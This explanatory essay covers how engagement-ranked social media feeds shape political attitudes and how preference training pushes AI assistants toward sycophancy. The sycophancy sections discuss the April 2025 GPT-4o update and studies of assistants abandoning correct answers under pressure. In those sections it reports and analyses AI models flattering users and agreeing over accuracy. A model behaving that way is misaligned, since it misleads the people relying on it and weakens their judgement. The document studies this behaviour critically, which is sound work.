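Economists distinguish between revealed preference, which they infer from what people do, and stated preference, which is what people say they want. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preference. So does an assistant trained to produce replies that users rate highly, to the extent that those ratings are quick reactions. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because survey answers may not predict what people do and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. But behaviour can mislead too, since people may reply to a post out of interest or disgust.

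Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference directly. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the posts in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions it expressed and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

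The posts chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. A language model rated them much as the readers did, so the differences do not just reflect how partisan readers interpret the posts.

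Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's posts slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 standard deviations), and the algorithm's posts made them feel a little happier as well as angrier. But they wanted to see its political posts less than the political posts in the chronological feed (−0.18). In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted the political posts in it.

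As a possible remedy, Milli and colleagues built each person a new feed from the ten posts they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and fewer posts came from political opponents. Such a feed could therefore strengthen confirmation bias.

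The side effect may be avoidable. Many posts had the same rating, and when the researchers broke these ties by favoring the less hostile post instead of choosing at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The researchers also had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. People might have welcomed civil posts from political opponents if there had been more of them.

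Ranking by stated preference sometimes shows people less from their own group than ranking by engagement does. Milli and colleagues cite work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues that found this for groups defined by race or religion. One possible explanation is that people favour their own race or religion without meaning to, and would correct this if asked, but favour their own political side on purpose.

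Some companies already use stated preferences to rank posts. At a workshop, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can help retain users. But people click on posts far more often than they answer surveys, so engagement still has the most influence.

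### Users' values and X's feed

People can also state their preferences more generally, as values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 715 American X users reported how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers then worked out which values made a post more likely to appear in "For You", X's main algorithmic feed.

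The researchers measured how closely each person's values matched the feed's, using a correlation that ranges from 1 (the same order of values) to −1 (the reverse order). For posts from followed accounts, the average was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values the algorithm amplified, it was −0.15. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study, Republicans had a slight positive match (0.04). The algorithm promoted posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

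To find out why, the researchers recorded what people did on X for 24 hours. The table shows how well the values in the posts matched those of the users who acted on them.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats on X argue with posts that offend their values, and that the algorithm treats these arguments as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts.

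The proposal fits the results, but the evidence on replies is thin. The researchers analysed 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. They acknowledge that the explanation still needs to be tested causally and with more data. Some reports also went further than the paper. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the actions, tended to go to content that matched people's values.

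X did not comment on the study, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and wrote that this was "no longer true", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said the company had known that angry replies were bringing people more posts of the kind that provoked them. A month earlier, it had therefore boosted the reply prediction 15-fold for posts by friends, which he said had reduced "ragebait" roughly tenfold.

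His figure is unverified, but the worked example shows how such a change could help. If the neighbour counts as a friend and the boost multiplies the reply weight, her post's score rises from 0.20 to 1.60, which is higher than the score of the stranger's insult. The same boost would raise the score of an infuriating post by a friend even more, so the benefit depends on friends provoking each other less than strangers do. The study used data from late 2024, so it cannot show how X's feed works now.

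An alternative is to let users choose the values themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ranked feeds by the values people selected. The new order was almost unrelated to the engagement-based one, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Epstein himself told 404 Media that such feeds could create "value echo chambers", similar to the side effect Milli and colleagues found.

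### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Milli and colleagues measured people's feelings just after they read each post, not lasting changes in opinion. The largest early experiments suggested that feeds do not cause such changes. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes showed no detectable change over periods of up to three months. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

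The Meta experiment may not have tested Facebook's usual algorithm. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that the company made emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the researchers did not account for them. People who kept the algorithmic feed may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual.

A second problem is that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. The table shows, in percentage points, how people who switched feeds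 differed from those who kept the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
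| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the "switched on" column are statistically significant, and none in the other column are. The "switched off" comparison involved about three times as many people, so if switching the algorithm off had moved opinions back by as much as switching it on moved them, the researchers would almost certainly have seen it.

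Switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly affect which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too firmly rooted to change in a few weeks, whereas views about a particular investigation or foreign leader may be weaker. Other opinions did change, but mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats.

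The direction of the changes matches what the algorithm promoted. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed about 20% more conservative posts but only 3% more liberal ones. It also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. X's feed resembled the biased writing assistants and hiring systems described earlier, which moved most people in one direction. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might have a different effect, or none on average.

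### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people followed. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. Some users start following those accounts and still see their posts after returning to the chronological feed. In the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points (60%) higher in the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

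Under this explanation, the Meta experiment found no effect because it began too late. Its participants had already used the algorithm for years and followed many accounts it had suggested, so a chronological feed would show them much the same people in a different order.

The experiment supports this explanation but does not confirm it, because the researchers switched the algorithm on for one group of users and off for a different group. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured. For example, people who want control over what they see may be more sensitive to losing it. A better test would switch the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again for the same people, to see whether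 their opinions moved back.

Following new accounts is also unlikely to explain the whole shift in opinion. The share of people who followed at least one conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%, a smaller change than in opinions of Zelensky. Much of the initial effect probably came from the algorithmic feed itself, with the new accounts helping it last.

### Changing the ranking rule

A chronological feed is also ranked, by time. Experiments that compare several ranking rules can show more than those that only switch an algorithm on or off, but researchers rarely control a platform's algorithm. William Brady and colleagues avoided this problem by using Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026.

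One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, in the style of the large platforms, and another showed them chronologically. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the few extreme users who post most of the hostile content. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), another account from the same university, gives a figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election.

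People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. Those with the diversified feed saw less hostile content and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more. All three feeds drew on the same network over the same weeks, so the differences must come from how the feeds selected and ordered posts. A ranked feed can therefore show less hostile content even when people on the network write the same posts.

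Kellogg Insight and Northwestern University describe the diversified feed differently, which affects how much its results prove. Kellogg Insight reports that the feed only reduced the influence of the politically extreme accounts that engagement-based feeds usually over-amplify, without assessing content. Northwestern University reports that it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If Northwestern's description is right, toxic posts fell partly because the researchers designed the feed to show fewer of them. Users' greater enjoyment is more informative, because no ranking rule could guarantee it.

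The accounts also conflict on how the engagement-based feed distorted users' view of what others accept. Northwestern's release quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users underestimated how acceptable others found them. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with Brady's explanation that users saw toxic posts provoke fights and concluded that their network disapproved. It also fits better with the fact that both accounts describe the result as surprising.

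*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement-based ranking made participants overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content, and this was linked to a stronger intention to post it themselves. A "bridging" algorithm, designed to favour posts that appeal across political divides, reduced this content but made people underestimate how common some of it was.

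The real Bluesky users did not change how they posted, liked or shared. They were also more left-wing than the general population, and the experiment lasted only eight weeks. It provides stronger evidence that a ranking rule changes how people see others than that it changes how they behave.

### Small effects on feelings towards the other party

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, but other researchers have shifted it by changing which posts people see. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile political posts down X's feed. After ten days, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties had shrunk by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

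In a larger test, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants either kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternatives. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up or toxic ones down, and others added news from reliable sources or posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

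Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap in feelings by about 1.5 points, equal to about two and a half years of its long-term rise in the United States (0.6 points a year on average). But the effect on the full index of polarisation was only 0.03 standard deviations, and it just passed the usual test of statistical significance in a study with ten main outcomes. The alternatives had no detectable effect on news knowledge, wellbeing or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

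The new rankings only slightly changed how long people spent on the platforms. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their normal feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect on polarisation if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone.

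### Common beliefs about feeds

Social media users see far more from their own political side than from the other, even in chronological feeds, because they choose whom to follow. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. But it also promoted activists from each user's own side, so it may have made both sides' feeds more partisan without creating the "filter bubble" that many people blame on algorithms, in which users see only views they share.

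Later studies cast doubt on the belief that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues note that these studies found people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that many viewers were already looking for such videos, though some may still have followed recommendations to them.

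The idea that feeds exploit cognitive biases has more support, though the studies do not measure a bias directly. They show that engagement-based ranking selects posts that provoke reactions, and that users would not have chosen many of the political ones. But someone who replies to an insult may have decided after careful thought that it deserved an answer. In that case, the error is in the ranking, which counts her reply as a sign that she wants more insults. To show that the feed exploits a bias, researchers would need evidence that people react in ways they would reject on reflection. They could, for example, ask people later whether they were glad they had replied.

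These experiments measured how much time people spent on platforms and what they did there, but not how well they could concentrate on anything else, so they did not test the belief that feeds have shortened people's attention spans.

The claim that ranking algorithms have polarised whole societies is the hardest to test. The experiments on Facebook and X changed the feeds of some users, but not those of most of the people writing the posts. If people have learned to write angrier posts because those get more replies, a chronological feed will contain angrier posts too, and comparing it with an algorithmic one won't measure that part of the effect. To measure it, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, chosen at random, and wait long enough for people to start writing differently.

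## How assistants learn to seek approval, and how far they resemble feeds

A feed's ranking program learns from what people click, and an assistant learns partly from how people rate its answers, through preference training. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the model learns to agree, even though nobody intended this.

### How preference training works

Developers usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes two answers to the same message, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to build a reward model, a second program that can score any answer. They need it because training involves far more answers than people could read.

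The developers fit the scores to the raters' choices using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

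Suppose the homeowner writes that £8,000 should be plenty for a new roof. The assistant could reply that a roof like hers usually costs about £11,000, or it could call £8,000 a sensible budget and add that some roofs cost more. If the accurate answer scores 1.0 for quality and the agreeable one 0.8, raters who cared only about quality would choose the agreeable answer about 45% of the time. If raters add 0.3 for agreement, the agreeable answer scores 1.1 and they choose it σ(0.1), or about 52.5%, of the time.

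The reward model has only the choices to learn from, so it scores the agreeable answer 0.1 higher. A language model that simply copied the raters would give that answer 52.5% of the time. Training can go much further, because it pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty is:

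odds after training = odds before training × e^(difference in score / β)

If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it will give the agreeable one 52.5% of the time when β is 1, 73% when β is 0.1 and more than 99% when β is 0.02. The neural network that judged sad faces exaggerated people's bias for a similar reason.

The agreeable answer wins in this example only because its bonus of 0.3 is larger than the 0.2 difference in quality. Preference training can still discourage a model from endorsing an obvious falsehood, where the difference in quality may be larger than the bonus. The risk of rewarding agreement over accuracy is greatest when the two answers are close in quality, or when raters can't tell which is more accurate. A rater who knows nothing about roofs may see no difference between £8,000 and £11,000, so even a tiny bonus for agreement would decide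 the comparison.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general condition. To a first approximation, training makes a model more sycophantic if answers that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than answers that don't. In their computational experiments, such differences in reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested.

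In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and others showed that several commercial assistants were sycophantic. They also found that raters in existing training data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts. Companies now combine raters' preferences with other rewards, such as rewards for correct answers, so sycophancy also depends on how much weight each reward gets.

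### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said the update also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

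OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Combined with other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

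Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the roof example shows how such changes can together favour the agreeable answer. Suppose raters add nothing for agreement, but two changes to the training each add 0.15 to the agreeable answer's score. Either change alone brings that score to 0.95, still below the accurate answer's 1.0, but both together bring it to 1.10. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how much each change had contributed.

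Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The users liked it, and most of the company's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the new version because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

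OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told the newspaper's reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Four employees also said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily.

The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was putting the test results ahead of the experts' unease (Willison, 2025). The A/B test was especially unsuitable for catching the model's excessive approval-seeking because it measured whether users approved of the model.

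User ratings can't have been the only cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from March 2025, was also too sycophantic. If the new reward first appeared in April, something else must have made the March version flatter people, possibly ordinary preference training. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

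### How people rate an assistant that disagrees

A company that corrects sycophancy may lose some of its users' approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be supportive and criticise only gently, and one to agree even when the user was wrong. The fourth had no extra instructions, so it was closest to an ordinary assistant.

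The researchers first tested how well each version kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. They then randomly assigned each of 200 people to one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Participants rated their version on five-point scales. The table shows these ratings relative to those of the accuracy-first version, adjusted for the topic and participants' initial views.

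| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Treated my view with respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the ordinary version about half a point more than the accuracy-first one. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary version, which was already agreeable.

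They did not penalise it either. A company that relied on these ratings could not have distinguished an ordinary assistant from one that abandoned almost all its correct answers under pressure. Each version had only about 50 users, so the study could have missed a small penalty like the one Conlon and Schwardmann found for their more sycophantic chatbot. ChatGPT's users objected to the GPT-4o update, perhaps because its flattery was blatant or because they remembered the previous version. Naveed and Fain's participants each used only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with.

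The results do not show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions, but people rated the versions after discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, so they had little chance to see which version was more accurate. The accuracy-first version also had instructions to be direct and brief and to skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Testing a version that disagreed just as often in a friendlier tone would help separate the two.

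People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version, although the overall test across all four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Because the questions had no right answers, the results can't show whether the doubt improved anyone's calibration.

In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, asked one version of the assistant for feedback and revised their drafts. Those who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, while the other groups added seven to nine, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since 64% of the participants described their English as advanced.

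### Assistants and feeds compared

Assistants and feeds both learn from people's reactions, so both can favour content that gets a reaction but doesn't benefit people. They differ in most other ways that matter for judgement.

| | Ranked feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the system learns to increase | Predicted clicks, replies and viewing time | Ratings of its answers, alongside other rewards such as correctness |
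| Where the content comes from | Posts that other people wrote | New text written for the user |
| How people use it | They scroll | They ask |
| What it can draw on about the user | Past behaviour and followed accounts | The current conversation and, with memory, earlier ones |
| How people can check it | By looking at the author, the replies and other posts | By following links, if it gives any, or looking elsewhere |
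| Number of voices | Many, often in conflict | One |
| Who pays | Mostly advertisers | Subscribers, businesses and, increasingly, advertisers |

Feeds and assistants learn from different signals, which encourage different faults. A feed that counts replies as a sign of interest promotes posts that start arguments, and this can make people overestimate how hostile others are. People rarely give a thumbs up to an assistant that starts an argument with them, so an assistant trained on ratings becomes too agreeable, which can make users too confident in their own views.

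An assistant can also match a user's views more closely than a feed can. If nobody has posted a good defence of the homeowner's £8,000 budget, a feed can't show her one, but an assistant can write one in seconds. Memory could make the match even closer. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Other people can correct errors more easily in a feed than in a conversation with an assistant. If a stranger posts a wrong price for a roof, a roofer may reply with the right one, and everyone who reads the replies will see it. A homeowner who asks an assistant gets a private answer, so she hears an objection only if the assistant raises it or she asks someone else.

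People who ask an assistant for something usually have a standard for judging the result, which people who open a feed to pass the time lack. If they ask it to fix a spreadsheet, for example, they can see whether the spreadsheet works. This advantage shrinks when people ask for reassurance or advice about their lives, because they may never learn whether the advice was good.

Feeds also learn faster than assistants. A feed can respond to each click, but OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. Staff can inspect an update before release, as the expert testers did in April 2025, but any fault they miss reaches every user within a day or two.

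### Advertising in ChatGPT

Most large social media platforms earn money from advertisements, so they earn more when people stay longer. Assistants used to depend mainly on subscriptions and business customers, but OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. By the end of August, the advertisements were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

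OpenAI's expansion of ChatGPT ads brought them to 89 countries, but only on the Free and Go plans. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that the Plus, Pro and Enterprise plans will remain without ads.

AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that the advertising system uses a separate language model to summarise the conversation, search for relevant advertisements and check whether any would be useful to the user. Suitable advertisements then compete in an auction, though the highest bidder does not always win. If users have agreed to personalised advertising, the system can also use non-sensitive information from past conversations. The homeowner might therefore ask about roofs on Monday and see a roofing company's offer on Thursday while revising an email.

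OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not show them in sensitive conversations, such as those about a user's own mental health. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* reports that advertisers get totals for measures such as clicks, but cannot see people's messages or the searches that led to their advertisements. This protects users' privacy, but it also leaves outsiders with little information for checking how the system behaves.

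In September 2026, OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let people chat with a business's AI after clicking its advertisement (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). It later let some American businesses publish similar agents for free, with a separate label. A roofing company's agent represents the company, so a homeowner should not treat its support for an expensive roof as a second opinion. She may forget this if the agent chats much like the assistant she was using a moment earlier.

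Advertisements give an AI company a reason to want more conversations, even if they never change an answer. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues for keeping them out of Claude because they would encourage the company to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a product has them.

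Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has benefited from making this argument. It mocked advertising in chatbots during the 2026 Super Bowl, and Claude's daily downloads more than tripled between January and mid-February, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. OpenAI denies using ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for its advertising, told AdExchanger that the aim was to create value for users.

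However, OpenAI's head of monetisation, Benji Shomair, said early results from Sponsored Agents were promising, particularly the depth of people's conversations with businesses (Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*). Deep conversations may mean that customers are comparing products carefully, or that the agents are good at keeping them talking.

### Time spent and return visits

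In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It said it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful.

Citing internal documents and interviews, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people came back had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

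None of this shows that OpenAI trained a model directly to bring people back. But a company can select for return visits without training for them, by building several versions of a model and releasing the one people return to most. This pressure is weaker than in a feed, which can choose among thousands of posts every time someone opens it.

Return visits are also an ambiguous sign of usefulness, because people return to flatterers as well as to good reference books. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This shows that heavy use isn't a reliable sign of benefit, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed the heaviest users, who may have been lonely or unhappy to begin with.

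OpenAI's figures also suggest that most use is brief. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. When ChatGPT reminded teenagers to take a break, nearly half did so or ended the chat within five minutes. There was no comparison group without the reminder, so it is unclear how many would have stopped anyway.

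### Will assistants repeat the history of feeds?

People who expect assistants to follow the same path as feeds can point to growing advertising revenue, competition for daily users and a change in what people ask. Practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%, while writing has fallen from 34% to 21% since July 2024 (Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Work-related requests have fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests (Rijo (2026), *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). If personal questions replace tasks with a checkable result, users will find it harder to notice when an assistant is pleasing them instead of helping them.

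The figures are weaker evidence than they seem. They are shares of a growing total, so the number of work requests may still have risen. They also cover only individual plans, and some people may have moved their work to employer accounts. Much practical advice, such as how to stop a tap dripping, is also easy to check.

The opposing argument is that assistants have customers who pay for results. A company that buys an assistant for its programmers wants working code, and will stop paying if the assistant praises faulty code. Longer conversations cost more to serve, so a provider charging a flat fee gains nothing directly from an extra hour of chat. Feeds never earned much from customers like these and relied mostly on advertising.

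Subscriptions still give companies an incentive to please users, who must decide whether to renew. Someone who pays for companionship may renew because the assistant flatters her. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found it colder than its more validating predecessor and felt that they had lost a friend. By the end of November, OpenAI let customers choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid".

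The GPT-4o update also suggests that advertising alone doesn't explain sycophancy, because ChatGPT became too sycophantic in the spring of 2025, many months before it carried any advertisements. The causes OpenAI identified, user ratings and a weakened main reward, could affect a company funded entirely by subscriptions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was already accusing OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025).

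Paying AI companies for completed tasks is therefore likely to protect judgement best when the buyer can check the work. It protects judgement less when people seek personal advice, where the user's satisfaction may be the only result the company can measure. Advertising gives companies another reason to prolong those conversations, but there is no public evidence yet that it has changed ChatGPT's answers.

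Researchers could test whether advertising changes the assistant by sending the same questions to plans with and without advertisements over many months. If it does, answers on the plans with advertisements should become more flattering or end more often with an invitation to keep talking. The comparison would be fair only if both plans used the same model, and it would not detect any change OpenAI made to all its plans at once.

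## Interface designs that prompt people to think and check

Companies can protect users' judgement by changing the interface around an assistant as well as by retraining the model. Most of these designs aim to make people check more answers, or to check the ones most likely to be wrong. A check is worth making when:

chance of error × loss from the error > cost of checking

Suppose the homeowner asks an assistant how to apply for a grant to insulate her roof, that one in ten of its answers to such questions is wrong, and that acting on a wrong answer would waste five hours. Checking the answer saves her at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 hours (30 minutes) on average. She should skip a check that takes an hour, such as queuing at the council office, but do one that takes 18 minutes, such as reading the official guidance.

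A check is worth at most half an hour, and less if it can miss the error. If reading the guidance would reveal only half of the errors, it is worth 15 minutes, so 18 minutes is too long to spend on it.

People act on their own estimates of these quantities, which may be wrong. If she thinks only one answer in a hundred is wrong, she will value a check at three minutes. The loss may also fall on someone other than the person who checks. A doctor spends time checking a diagnosis, but the patient suffers most if it is wrong.

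| What the design changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user's estimate of the chance of error | Warnings, stated confidence, coloured ratings |
| The loss from an error | Rewards for accuracy |
| The cost of checking | Links to sources, explanations that are easy to follow |
| Whether the user can skip thinking | Answering first, compulsory waits and questions |

Some evidence suggests that people do weigh effort against benefit in this way. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) found that people followed fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn a bonus. Shaw and Nave later found the same when they combined payment with feedback. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. If so, a design that makes checking easier may work better than one that tells people to be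 careful.

### How often people check unprompted

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to an assistant's checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without expressing doubt.

The true rate of checking could be higher or lower. The records omit clicks on links, checks made elsewhere, and answers that users read but did not reply to. Some users who disputed an answer may have done so from memory. A language model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed. All the conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection.

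Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help fell into this group, compared with 5% of those that began with writing. The checking rule may explain the difference, since faulty code often fails when someone runs it, so checking it takes little effort.

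The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because about a third of the supposed appeals to authority in a small audit were false matches, and the exported records may have lost links that users saw. Lost links may explain why only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search assistant built around citing sources, contained a web address.

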